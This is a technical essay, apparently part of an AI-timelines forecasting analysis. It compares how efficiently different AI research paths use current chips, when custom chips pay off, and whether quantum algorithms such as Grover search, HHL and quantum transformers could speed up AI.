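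| Path | Dominant operation | How well current AI chips do it | G today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Dense matrix multiplication | Very well: 97% of peak for the operation alone, 35–50% for a whole training run | 1 |
| Recurrent and sparse networks | Short steps that depend on each other, scattered memory reads | Fairly badly: about a third of peak for sparse matrices | 0.1–0.4 |
| Hybrid statistical-symbolic AI | Logical search beside a neural network | Badly: about 15% of peak for logic | 0.15–0.5 |
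| Evolutionary algorithms | Simulated environments | Well for simple physics, badly for varied worlds | 0.01–1 |
| Brain simulation | Messages between neurons, scattered memory updates | Very badly: about 1% of peak | 0.002–0.03 |

The neuromorphic path shares most of its operations with the second and last rows. The cognitive-science path has no settled workload, so its range should be at least as wide as the range for hybrid AI.

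A forecaster also has to check how R_i was estimated. If the estimate is based on the GPU hours used by a working program, it already includes the program's inefficiency, and multiplying by G would count that inefficiency twice.

### Logical search in hybrid systems

The best measurements outside deep learning are for hybrid systems. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, ran six of them on a GPU. Matrix multiplication used 96.8% of the chip's peak throughput, multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector used 32.5%, and logical operations used 14.7%.

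One of the six was AlphaGeometry, a Google system that proves geometry theorems with a language model and a logic engine. The symbolic part did 19.3% of the operations but took 63.8% of the running time. The neural part therefore got through

(80.7 ÷ 36.2) ÷ (19.3 ÷ 63.8) ≈ 7.4

times as many operations per second. AlphaGeometry as a whole gets about 0.45 times as much work from the GPU as it would if everything ran at the neural part's speed. The same calculation gives 0.16 for NVSA, a system for visual puzzles. According to *NSFlow* (2025), its symbolic part takes 87% of the time for 19% of the operations.

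Logic runs inefficiently on a GPU mainly because it branches. When the items in a group that a GPU handles together need different instructions, some have to wait. In Wan and colleagues' measurements, 96% of each group was active during matrix multiplication and 54% during logic. Logical search also accesses memory irregularly, so it used 70% of the available memory bandwidth while leaving most of the arithmetic units idle. *CogSys* (2025) reports that data transfer caused half of the total delay in its symbolic workloads, and that over 80% of this transfer delay came from moving data from the main processor to the GPU.

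Wan and colleagues designed a small co-processor for this work, to sit beside a GPU's ordinary units, and claim speed-ups of 12 to 50 times. The symbolic and probabilistic parts took 35–64% of the running time in the six systems, so removing them would make the systems only 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast. The claimed speed-ups can therefore apply only to those parts, unless the neural part also became faster.

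Even a real 50-fold gain may not take a logical search much further. In the worst case, the search doubles with every extra yes-or-no choice, so a chip 50 times as fast could handle only five or six more choices in the same time. Good solvers avoid the worst case on many problems, but the risk of doubling is still a reason to expect faster hardware to help logical search less than deep learning, where more compute has brought steady improvement.

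Designers can also change the system to suit the chip. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorted 17 hybrid designs by type, and 14 of them already worked on vectors instead of separate logical symbols. Some build the logical rules into the neural network. But vector form doesn't guarantee efficiency, because many of these vector operations do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch. The same study found that symbolic operations typically used less than 10% of a GPU's arithmetic units.

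### Simulated environments

In conventional robot training, a CPU simulates the robot and its surroundings while a GPU trains the neural network, and the two exchange data at every step. Nvidia's Isaac Gym and Google's Brax, both released in 2021, put the simulation and the training on the same accelerator, where thousands of simulated robots can run at once. The Isaac Gym paper reported training 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the conventional arrangement. Most of that gain came from rewriting software for existing chips, so a path's G can rise sharply without new hardware.

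How much this helps an evolutionary path depends on how much of the work is simulating the environment. MTAIR counts the computation needed for the environment, which earlier estimates mostly ignored, as well as the computation in the evolving brains. If the environment takes half of all operations and runs at a hundredth of the brains' speed, G is about 0.02, and moving the environment onto the accelerator at full speed would raise it to 1. If the environment takes only 1% of operations at the same slow speed, G starts at about 0.5 and can at most double.

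The robot results are probably close to the best case, because they involve many copies of one simple scene, which suits a GPU. A world rich enough for intelligence to evolve might contain many different creatures doing different things, and the simulation would then branch much as logical search does.

### Brain simulation

Brain simulations have recently reached human scale, at least in neuron count. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. It sustained 24.44 × 10^15 operations per second, or 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18. A well-run training job uses a share of peak 32 to 45 times as high.

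The handicap may be much larger on AI chips. LineShine's peak is for 64-bit arithmetic. On an AI chip, a brain simulation that couldn't use the matrix units would also miss their gain, which is 15-fold on Nvidia's H100. Together, the two factors give about 1/500, the bottom of the range in the table.

Communication is the main difficulty. A neuron occasionally sends a brief signal, called a spike, to thousands of others. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message between processes was 357 bytes long, but the network's links need messages of several thousand bytes to reach full speed. Sent separately, the simulation's messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The researchers therefore bundled messages travelling in the same direction and made use of the delay before signals in the brain arrive. With these changes, the whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did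 with standard communication software.

They also used matrix hardware to avoid storing the model's 100 trillion synapses, which would take an enormous amount of memory. Whenever a neuron fires, the program recreates its connections from a random-number formula, using the processor's matrix instructions to generate the random numbers. This works because the model's synapses never change. A program simulating a brain that learns would have to store its synapses, which took about three times as much memory in Feng and colleagues' tests.

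Other simulations have reported how slowly they run.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9–10 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 32 |

*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports the macaque result. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo describes the mouse simulation, a joint project with the Allen Institute on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The mouse simulation's reported speed is less certain because the source is a personal blog, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

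The two models have almost the same number of synapses, but the macaque model used 32 GPUs and the mouse model a large supercomputer. The macaque model treats each neuron as a single point, while the mouse model divides each neuron into many interacting compartments and solves equations for all of them. Golosio and colleagues note that communication between machines is the main bottleneck with point neurons. Detailed neurons add much more arithmetic, which chips can do in parallel. The level of detail therefore changes both R and G, usually in the same direction, so a forecaster who draws them independently will produce combinations that make little sense.

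The slowdown also lengthens childhood, which the formula leaves out. Growing up takes about 18 years, so at 15 seconds per simulated second, a simulated brain would need about 270 years. Adding chips speeds up the simulation only while communication between them keeps pace. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 cut parallel efficiency from 93% to 71%. Copying an adult brain would avoid the long childhood, but would require measuring the adult's synapses first.

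### Why the gap grows

A path's G can fall even if nobody's chips get worse. Logical search and brain simulation depend heavily on memory bandwidth, which has been getting cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic. If Nvidia's growth rates per dollar, 8% a year against 41%, lasted ten years, a path limited by bandwidth would fall behind by a factor of

(1.41 ÷ 1.08)^10 ≈ 14.

Moving the work to CPUs might not help much. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) reports that CPU performance also improved by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, down from 48% at the peak of Moore's law. Those data are old, and chips with large on-chip memories could break the bandwidth trend. Still, a forecaster who multiplies one fast-growing price trend by a fixed G for each path will probably be too optimistic about every path that doesn't run on matrix arithmetic.

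### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) explains such gaps by arguing that hardware influences which ideas researchers pursue. She defines a hardware lottery as a case in which a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her modern example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that groups artificial neurons into capsules. Each capsule represents a feature and properties such as its position and rotation, and the capsules then vote on what the larger object is. Researchers hoped this would correct weaknesses in standard image networks, such as their poor handling of rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but much worse on GPUs and TPUs, because their voting and routing steps are hard to express as large matrix multiplications. *Learning with Capsules*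 (2022), a survey of the field, attributes part of the problem to software tuned for a small set of standard operations.

It's hard to say how much the hardware mattered. Capsule networks may just have been a worse idea. The first one also came from Google's research group, and Google had its own AI chips. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

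Neural networks are a better-documented case, because hardware first held them back and later helped them. Researchers had most of the main algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were poorly suited to them. Several specialised machines of that period were geared towards logic programming, which suited symbolic AI, then the leading approach. Neural-network chips of the 1990s had too few buyers to fund new versions. Neural networks eventually ran well on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for games and film. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

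Thompson and Spanuth explain the lottery in economic terms. They divide computing into a fast lane, where customers get custom chips, and a slow lane, where they depend on CPUs that barely improve. A custom chip works best for calculations that run in parallel, follow a regular pattern, need little memory access and tolerate low precision. Deep learning has all four properties. Brain simulation is highly parallel but needs constant memory access, and logical search lacks at least the first three. A field can also end up in the slow lane because its market is too small or its many small users can't organise a joint purchase.

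Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many custom chips a manufacturer would have to build to recover its costs.

| Yearly improvement of the CPUs it competes with | Chip 100 times as fast | Chip twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 83,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
| 8% | 15,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

A custom chip becomes worthwhile at much lower volumes when competing hardware improves slowly. A path stuck with slow-improving hardware therefore has more reason to get its own chip, which partly offsets the growing gap. LineShine has two processors per node, so Feng and colleagues' run used about 37,000 processors. A machine of that size built only for brain simulation would justify a custom chip with a 100-fold advantage, but not one with a twofold advantage. The costs behind these figures date from 2018 or earlier, so current thresholds may be higher.

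### When a custom chip pays

The same reasoning works in dollars. Let D be the cost of designing a chip, k its advantage in cost-effectiveness, and S what a project would otherwise spend on compute. With the chip, the project pays D plus S ÷ k for the same work, so the chip pays only if

S > D × k ÷ (k − 1).

For a chip that costs $500 million to design and is three times as cost-effective, the threshold is $750 million. A twofold advantage raises it to $1 billion. A 100-fold advantage lowers it only to $505 million, because the project must still recover the design cost. The $500 million figure is illustrative and well above older estimates. Hooker gives $30–80 million and two to three years for a new chip. Rewriting software adds to the cost. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports an estimate of $11 per line of code from an earlier version of Thompson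 and Spanuth's work.

The time a chip takes to develop can matter as much as its cost. If rival chips improve by 41% a year, a threefold advantage shrinks to about 1.3 times after two and a half years, and the threshold rises to $2.3 billion. If they improve by only 8% a year, as on work limited by memory bandwidth, the threshold rises to about $840 million. If there is also a 50% chance that the algorithm changes before the chip is ready, every threshold doubles.

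A project with a fixed budget B can either spend it all on existing chips or pay D to design custom chips and spend the rest on them, whichever gives it more compute. The second option gives as much compute as spending k × (B − D) on existing chips.

| Budget | Equivalent in existing chips | Multiple of the original budget |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | 1 |
| $1 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.5 |
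| $2 billion | $4.5 billion | 2.25 |
| $10 billion | $28.5 billion | 2.85 |

A final, very large HLMI project, such as a government project on the scale that MTAIR allows, could therefore afford to design a chip for almost any path and would get nearly the whole threefold gain. The difficulty comes earlier, when a small research group has to produce the evidence needed to persuade someone to spend billions. If the group's G is 0.01, it needs 100 times as much money as a deep-learning group to run an experiment with the same amount of useful computation.

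### Does success attract hardware?

One reply to Hooker is that a good idea eventually gets the hardware it needs. If so, a low G today means only that a path hasn't succeeded yet, and forecasters would be wrong to treat it as a permanent handicap.

Deep learning since 2012 supports this reply. Nvidia and Google built matrix hardware for neural networks only after networks trained on ordinary hardware had given convincing results. Hardware has also followed changes within deep learning. In 2020 Hooker complained that chips couldn't benefit from pruning, which sets unimportant parameters to zero, but predicted that they soon would. Nvidia's chips can now skip zeros, though only when the zeros follow a regular pattern.

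The cases before 2012 are less favourable. Neural networks went decades without lasting hardware, and took off only because the video game market had already funded a suitable chip. Capsule networks did attract some interest from hardware designers. *NASCaps* (2020) describes CapsAcc, an accelerator designed for the steps that other chips didn't support, but this was only a proposal, and the 2022 survey still called for more flexible tools. The right hardware doesn't guarantee success either. The company behind the Connection Machine, a specialised computer of the 1980s, went bankrupt after its government funding ran out.

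Examples of successful ideas attracting specialised hardware also suffer from survivorship bias. Ideas that never got far enough for anyone to build a chip for them are mostly forgotten, so nobody can count them.

The reply therefore seems right for a path that can produce a convincing result on hardware made for something else, but it fails for one that needs its own hardware before it can achieve much. Hybrid AI probably belongs in the first group, since AlphaGeometry performed impressively despite using GPUs inefficiently. Brain simulation is closer to the second. Its current results are useful to neuroscientists, but a simulated brain may have to be nearly complete, and able to learn, before it does any economically valuable work.

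### Can AI make custom chips cheap?

A second reply is that AI will lower the cost of chip design until a chip is affordable even for minor paths. The threshold is proportional to D, so a tenfold cut in the total cost would lower it from $750 million to $75 million. Google's chief scientist expects AI to shorten the full design cycle from about 18 months to weeks, and the start-up Ricursive Intelligence has raised $335 million to automate the process.

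A tenfold cut in D is hard to reach because D includes work that a design tool doesn't do. Suppose that 60% of the $500 million is for design and the rest is for preparing manufacture, testing the chip and converting software. If AI made the design free, D would fall to $200 million and the threshold to $300 million. AI could reduce the software costs too, but the chip would still have to be manufactured. Faster design also helps GPU makers improve their rival product sooner.

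Timing further limits this reply, because the tools that would make chip design cheap are mostly products of deep learning. By the time they can design a complete chip for brain simulation with little human help, deep learning may be close to HLMI itself. The slower paths may then get their hardware gain too late to affect the forecast date.

Minor paths have cheaper options. Field-programmable gate arrays avoid most of the cost of a new chip, though they are slow to program. A GPU maker could also add a small block for unusual calculations. Wan and colleagues' co-processor occupies 6 square millimetres, a tiny fraction of a large GPU's area. But niche users can't count on getting that space. Nvidia, for example, has cut back on 64-bit arithmetic.

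### Why a better number wouldn't be enough

Measurements like those above could fill many of the gaps in MTAIR, but the feedback between a path's hardware and its success would remain. A path's hardware gain affects its early results, which affect its funding, and that funding determines whether anyone builds a chip that raises the gain.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Two paths each have $100 million to spend on compute. Path X suits existing chips and has a G of 1, while path Y has a G of 0.1. Investors will give $1 billion to any path with a convincing early result. A custom chip costs $500 million to design and would raise either path's G to 3.

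Suppose that a convincing result takes $5 million worth of compute, measured at X's efficiency. Y's $100 million is worth $10 million on that measure, so both paths succeed. Each path's developers then design a chip and spend their remaining $500 million on copies, which leaves both paths with the equivalent of $1.5 billion and removes Y's handicap. Now suppose that a convincing result takes $50 million worth of compute. X succeeds as before, but Y fails and still has the equivalent of $10 million, 150 times less than X.

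Y's measured G was 0.1 in both cases, but one ended with no gap and the other with a 150-fold gap. A forecaster who used an average, such as a 12-fold gap, would describe a situation that never occurs.

MTAIR can't represent this loop directly because its model is acyclic, meaning no quantity can affect itself, even through a chain of others. A forecaster can work around this by simulating one year at a time, so that each year's funding depends on the previous year's results. A simpler method is to give each path two states, neglected and adopted. A neglected path uses its measured G and has a small research budget. Once it produces a convincing result, it becomes adopted and gets a larger budget, and its G rises after a delay of three to five years. Three years allows time to design and make a chip, and five years matches the gap between deep learning's breakthrough on GPUs and Nvidia's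 matrix units.

The most important input is then the yearly probability that a neglected path produces a convincing result on hardware that doesn't suit it. Forecasters can't get this probability by measuring chips, and they have only a handful of historical cases from which to estimate it.

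## Testing whether a quantum computer could speed up AI

A custom chip does the same operations as an ordinary one, but faster or more cheaply. A quantum computer does almost every operation more slowly, so it can finish a task sooner only if the task takes far fewer operations. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, starts from this requirement because current quantum technology is unlikely ever to match the operation rates of ordinary ("classical") computers.

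The saving depends on the calculation, so a forecaster has to ask the same questions about each AI workload.

1. Has anyone found a quantum algorithm that needs fewer steps than the best classical one?
2. How large is the speed-up? A quadratic one turns N steps into about √N, a quartic one turns N into its fourth root, and an exponential one turns N into something close to its logarithm.
3. Can the data get into the quantum computer fast enough?
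4. Can the user get the answer out?
5. Where is the crossover point, the problem size above which the quantum computer finishes first, and how long does a run of that size take?

One bad answer is enough to rule out a practical benefit.

### Grover search

Suppose a program has to find the one right answer among N candidates and can identify it only by checking. A classical computer checks half of the candidates on average. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm needs about (π/4)√N checks. For a million candidates, that is about 785 checks instead of 500,000.

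The algorithm starts with every candidate at the same amplitude, 1/√N, and repeats two steps. First, a checking circuit flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude. Then a second operation replaces each amplitude a with twice the average minus a. With four candidates, all amplitudes start at 1/2. The flip changes the right answer's amplitude to −1/2 and lowers the average to 1/4. The second step takes each wrong answer's amplitude to 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the right answer's to 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, so reading the qubits gives the right answer with certainty. With more candidates, each early round adds about 2/√N to the right answer's amplitude, so the number of rounds needed grows with √N. The program has to stop when that amplitude peaks, because further rounds shrink it.

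Grover's method works on any problem where someone can build a circuit to check answers. This makes it attractive for the logical search in hybrid AI, where each extra yes-or-no choice can double the work. With n choices there are 2^n combinations, but Grover's method needs only about 2^(n/2) checks, so it can handle twice as many choices in the same number of steps.

Quantum search offers much less to deep learning. Training by gradient descent calculates which way to change each parameter instead of trying settings blindly. Even if a quantum computer cut the number of steps in a blind search over billions of parameters to its square root, the search would still be far slower than gradient descent.

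### The crossover calculation

Let q be the time for one quantum operation, C the number of operations a classical cluster does per second, and m the number of operations it takes either machine to check a candidate. Leaving out small constants,

classical time = N × m ÷ C

quantum time = √N × m × q.

The two search times are equal when √N = q × C. If a quantum operation takes 10^-5 seconds and the cluster does 10^15 operations a second, √N is 10^10 and break-even comes at 10^20 candidates, about the number of combinations of 66 yes-or-no choices. The size of the check doesn't affect this number, but it does affect the search time, which at break-even is m × q² × C seconds on both machines.

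| Operations per candidate | Time at break-even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 32 years |
| 2 million (one input through a network with a million parameters) | 6,300 years |

At that point the quantum computer merely matches the cluster's speed. It is ten times as fast as the cluster only when the problem has 100 times as many candidates, and that larger problem takes it ten times as long as the break-even one.

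The cluster in this example is also slow, since 10^15 operations a second is roughly the 16-bit peak speed of a single H100. Against 100,000 H100s, the break-even time is over 300 years even at one operation per candidate. Classical hardware also keeps improving. If the same money buys 41% more classical operations each year, quantum operations have to get 19% faster each year to keep the break-even time constant.

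### Why more machines help less

A thousand classical computers can finish a search a thousand times as fast as one, because each checks only a thousandth of the candidates. A thousand quantum computers can split N candidates in the same way, but each still needs √(N ÷ 1,000) rounds, so the search finishes only about 32 times as fast as on one. The rounds can't run in parallel, because each one works on the amplitudes that the previous one produced.

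Cutting the 32-year search to 12 days, a factor of 1,000, would therefore take a million quantum computers. Multiplying the number of quantum and classical computers by the same factor doesn't change the break-even time, but it increases the break-even problem size by that factor.

### What more detailed estimates give

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a Toffoli gate, the basic logic operation for this kind of program, would take about 170 microseconds on superconducting qubits with the surface code. That is 17 times the figure in the example above. Break-even time grows with the square of q, so this change alone would lengthen the example's break-even time from 28 hours to about 11 months.

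They also allowed for speed-ups of any degree d, where M calls to a subroutine on the quantum computer replace M^d calls on the classical one. The break-even time is

t_Q × (t_Q × S ÷ t_C)^(1/(d − 1)),

where t_Q and t_C are the times per call and S is the gain from running the classical program in parallel. Their most concrete case is simulated annealing, which looks for a good solution by making random changes and gradually becoming stricter about which ones to keep. On a test problem with 512 interacting bits, one step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical processor core.

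| Speed-up | One classical core | 1,000-fold parallel gain | Million-fold parallel gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes an existing algorithm for this problem. The other rows show how much the degree of the speed-up matters, but Babbush and colleagues could name only a few quartic speed-ups, such as one for finding a hidden pattern in noisy multi-dimensional data.

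Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, made almost every assumption in the quantum computer's favour. They gave it 10,000 logical qubits, operations that take 10 microseconds each, and the ability to make any two qubits interact. They compared it with one classical chip the size of Nvidia's A100 and calculated how much work each call could contain if the quantum computer had to overtake the chip within 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. With a quadratic speed-up, each call could contain only 68 single-bit logical operations, or a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication. The simple example above allows 10 operations in the same time, so the two results roughly agree. A cubic speed-up allows 45,800 multiplications and a quartic one allows 2.8 million, so running even a million-parameter network once per call would require a quartic speed-up.

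These results depend on the classical computer being able to work in parallel. For a check that must run strictly step by step, Hoefler and colleagues found that even a quadratic speed-up would allow several thousand 16-bit operations per call, though they consider that case extremely unrealistic. Faster error correction would help more. If Toffoli gates took a hundredth of the time, the annealing example with a 1,000-fold parallel gain would break even after 32 days. If they took a thousandth, it would break even after 7.7 hours, but Babbush and colleagues think reaching that speed would probably take a significant breakthrough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that a practical gain from Grover search in the medium term would need error correction with much lower overhead, or some way to do without it. On slower hardware, such as linked ion traps, Babbush and colleagues estimate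 that a Toffoli gate would take about 17 milliseconds, 100 times as long, which would multiply every quadratic break-even time by 10,000.

The searches can also be judged by how many operations they need. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts broad practical advantage from machines that can do between 10^9 and 10^12 quantum operations in a computation. Such a machine could run the 28-hour search, which takes 10^10 operations, but not the 32-year search, which takes 10^14.

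### Getting data in and answers out

Larger speed-ups would avoid the crossover problem, but many apply to large data sets, and quantum computers take in data very slowly. If each of 10,000 logical qubits accepts one bit every 10 microseconds, the machine loads one gigabit a second. Hoefler and colleagues put the classical chip's rate at 10,000 gigabits a second.

For a language model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters, reading the parameters once would take the quantum computer more than nine minutes. Nvidia's B200 takes about 9 milliseconds. If the quantum computer had to reread them for every token, it would generate about six tokens an hour, whatever algorithm it used.

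Many quantum algorithms for machine learning assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let the computer look up many stored entries in superposition. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the problem themselves.

A quantum computer's output is also limited. Although n qubits have 2^n amplitudes, a theorem that Alexander Holevo published in 1973 implies that a reader can extract at most n bits from the qubits. Quantum computers are best suited to problems that have a short description and a short answer but need a great deal of calculation, such as breaking a code or calculating a molecule's energy. Learning from trillions of words is a poor fit because the input is so long.

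### Linear equations and the HHL algorithm

The best-known exponential speed-up relevant to machine learning is the HHL algorithm, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009. It solves systems of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a known table of numbers, b a known list and x the unknown list. Regression and several kinds of classification can be reduced to solving such systems. A classical computer needs at least N steps to write down N unknowns. HHL encodes them in the amplitudes of qubits, with 30 qubits enough for a billion unknowns, and the number of steps it needs grows with the logarithm of N.

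Aaronson set out the conditions for this speed-up in a 2015 commentary on quantum machine learning.

- The computer must be able to load b quickly as a quantum state.
- It must be able to apply A efficiently, which usually means that A is mostly zeros and that a short program can calculate the rest.
- A must be well-conditioned, so that small changes in b don't cause huge changes in x.
- The user must want only a summary of x, and not all its values.

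The last condition alone excludes many uses. With 30 qubits, each run gives at most 30 bits, so reading out a billion 16-bit values would take over 500 million runs. A classical computer would have finished long before then.

Some problems meet all four conditions. Zhao and colleagues describe an electrical network with a huge number of connections, where the unknowns are the currents. An engineer wants only the total heat that certain components give off, so the answer is a single number. If a simple rule generates the network, little data has to be loaded.

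*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) notes that HHL inspired hundreds of other quantum algorithms for machine learning, optimisation and numerical work. HHL's own advantage is well supported because it follows from the widely held conjecture that quantum computers are strictly more powerful than classical ones, but not all the algorithms derived from it have this support.

### Speed-ups that disappeared

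In 2018 Ewin Tang removed one of the most promising speed-ups. Aaronson describes the problem in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*. A shop has a large, incomplete table of which users like which products and wants to recommend something new. If a few underlying tastes explained most of the table, a quantum algorithm from 2016 could do this in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the table's size, far fewer than any classical algorithm known at the time needed.

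The quantum algorithm also assumed that the shop kept its data in a binary tree, with each branch storing the sum of the squares of the entries below it. Tang realised that a classical computer could use the same tree to pick entries with probability proportional to their squares. Suppose four entries are 1, 2, 2 and 4. Their squares are 1, 4, 4 and 16, so the left branch holds 5 and the right branch 20. A program that goes right with probability 20/25 and then right again with probability 16/20 lands on the last entry with probability 16/25. A modest sample of rows and columns picked this way is enough to estimate the underlying tastes, so the number of steps in Tang's classical algorithm also grows with the logarithm of the table's size.

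Much of the apparent quantum advantage had come from comparing a quantum computer that had well-organised data with a classical one that didn't. Researchers have since ruled out other exponential speed-ups for tables with only a few underlying patterns. Smaller, polynomial speed-ups survive in some of these cases, but they still have to pass the crossover test. Advantages claimed from experiments can disappear too. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes how a quantum simulation of a magnet beat brute-force classical methods, until classical programs that made better use of the problem's structure reproduced the results.

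A forecaster should give little weight to a new claim of exponential quantum speedup until researchers have had a few years to look for a classical algorithm that matches it with the same access to the data.

### Transformers on a quantum computer

Researchers have tried to apply both Grover search and HHL to transformers. On the figures used above, Grover search would speed up attention only on texts of more than 10^20 tokens, far longer than anyone has any use for. Most of a token's attention scores in a long text are close to zero, and if only one of n earlier tokens matters, a quantum search could find it in about √n checks. For 8,192 tokens, that is about 90 checks instead of 8,192. But the classical cluster does 10^10 operations in the time of one quantum operation, so the quantum search would be faster only when √n exceeds 10^10.

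In 2024 Naixu Guo and colleagues proposed a way to run an entire trained transformer with quantum linear algebra. They assume that circuits already exist to apply the model's weight matrices to the amplitudes, that certain measures of the matrices' size stay small, and that the user wants only the next token. The next-token assumption is reasonable because language models generate text one token at a time. The circuit assumption is much harder to accept. Trained parameters follow no known formula, so a circuit for 70 billion of them would need on the order of 70 billion operations, which is the same loading problem as before.

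Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023 to train networks by turning many steps of gradient descent into one very large system of linear equations. Their method requires a pruned network with most parameters at zero, a training process in which disturbances die out quickly, and a limited number of steps before the user reads out the parameters. They tested how well ordinary networks of 7 to 103 million parameters met these conditions, and found early training the most promising stage. The proposal is poorly suited to current language models trained from scratch, because they have no pruned version at the start and their training is long.

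### Barren plateaus

Other researchers want to replace the neural network itself with a quantum circuit. A classical computer gradually tunes the circuit's settings, much as it would tune a network's parameters. This requires estimating the slope, which is how much the model's score changes when a setting changes slightly. In many large circuits, the slope shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, leaving it close to zero at almost all settings. Researchers call this a barren plateau.

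A quantum computer has to estimate the slope from random outcomes, and distinguishing a slope of size g from zero takes about 1/g² runs. If the typical slope with n qubits is 2^(−n/2), that is about 2^n runs. With 50 qubits and a million runs a second, estimating a single slope would take about 36 years.

Using shallow circuits or building symmetries into the design can avoid barren plateaus, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that these methods tend to remove the quantum advantage as well. In the standard cases where researchers can prove that no plateau exists, the part of the circuit's behaviour that affects the score stays within a small portion of the enormous space of amplitudes. A classical computer can keep track of that portion, sometimes with the help of initial measurements from a quantum computer.

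This is a serious objection to most quantum models trained today, but it isn't a proof about all possible ones. It also concerns only the score, an average over many runs. A model's score could be easy to calculate even if no classical computer can imitate its individual outputs.

### Google's case for quantum machine learning

Huang, Broughton and colleagues at Google Quantum AI built models with this property in *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025). The strongest recent case that quantum computers could help with learning comes from their work and that of Zhao and colleagues, who are from Google, two universities and the company Oratomic.

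| Task | What the researchers proved | What they ran |
|---|---|---|
| Generating strings of bits | Quantum computers can learn some patterns that classical computers can't generate efficiently, under standard conjectures | 68 physical qubits |
| Shortening a quantum circuit | No classical method can do it efficiently in general, unless classical computers can match quantum ones | 40 physical qubits |
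| Classifying and condensing ordinary data | Classical machines need exponentially more memory | Classical simulations of a method that needs fewer than 60 logical qubits |

In the first task, the model receives an input string and has to produce output strings with the right probabilities. The more zeros the input contains, the harder it is for a classical computer to generate the output. A classical computer can still learn the circuit's settings efficiently from a mixture of easier and harder inputs. The training avoids barren plateaus, and it is consistent with the argument about classical simulation because only generating the output needs a quantum computer.

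The experiment ran 12 layers on the 68 qubits, equivalent to a shallow circuit of 816 qubits. Transformers and decision trees trained on the same data did well at small sizes but fell behind as the size grew. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that better classical simulators may still be able to simulate 816 shallow qubits. To go beyond what classical computers can simulate, they use data from an earlier 67-qubit experiment, which their mapping translates into 34,304 shallow qubits. About a million samples would be enough to train that model, and a quantum computer could produce them in seconds. By their estimate, it would outperform the Frontier supercomputer even if Frontier ran for 18,000 years.

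The experiment's weak point is its data, which Huang and colleagues generated from a circuit of the same kind as the model, with settings they had chosen in advance. The experiment therefore tests whether a quantum model can recover another quantum circuit, and gives little evidence about how such a model would perform on text, images or human behaviour. They list finding practical data that suit such models as future work.

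Huang and colleagues' divide-and-conquer method for other circuits may be more widely useful. Even without a barren plateau, a circuit can have exponentially many settings that are better than any nearby setting but not the best overall. The method trains small overlapping pieces of the circuit separately, then joins them using extra qubits. For shallow circuits, the number of these suboptimal settings then no longer grows with the size of the problem. Huang and colleagues used the method to find short versions of long circuits that simulate a physical system, with 20 qubits for the system and 20 extra qubits. This could reduce the resources needed for quantum simulation, but it isn't a step towards a language model.

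Zhao and colleagues' method works directly with ordinary data and needs no QRAM, because it uses each example once and then discards it. Suppose M examples arrive in random order, each giving one of N items and its label, 0 or 1. Whenever an item labelled 1 arrives, the computer rotates the phase of that item's amplitude by a small angle, π × N ÷ M. Each item appears about M/N times, so the rotations for an item labelled 1 add up to about π, which flips the sign of its amplitude. Flipping the sign of every item labelled 1 is the checking step of Grover search, and many other quantum algorithms use it too.

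They used this and a new way of reading out results to prove that a small quantum computer can classify data, reduce them to a few main factors and solve linear systems, while a classical machine needs almost enough memory to hold the whole problem. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture about computing, which is rare in this field. In simulations with film reviews and gene-activity data, the quantum method needed 10,000 to 1,000,000 times less memory than the classical methods they tested.

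Classical memory is cheap, though. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each and fit on a phone. The 60 logical qubits would take about 75,000 physical ones in the surface code at a grid width of 25. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice.

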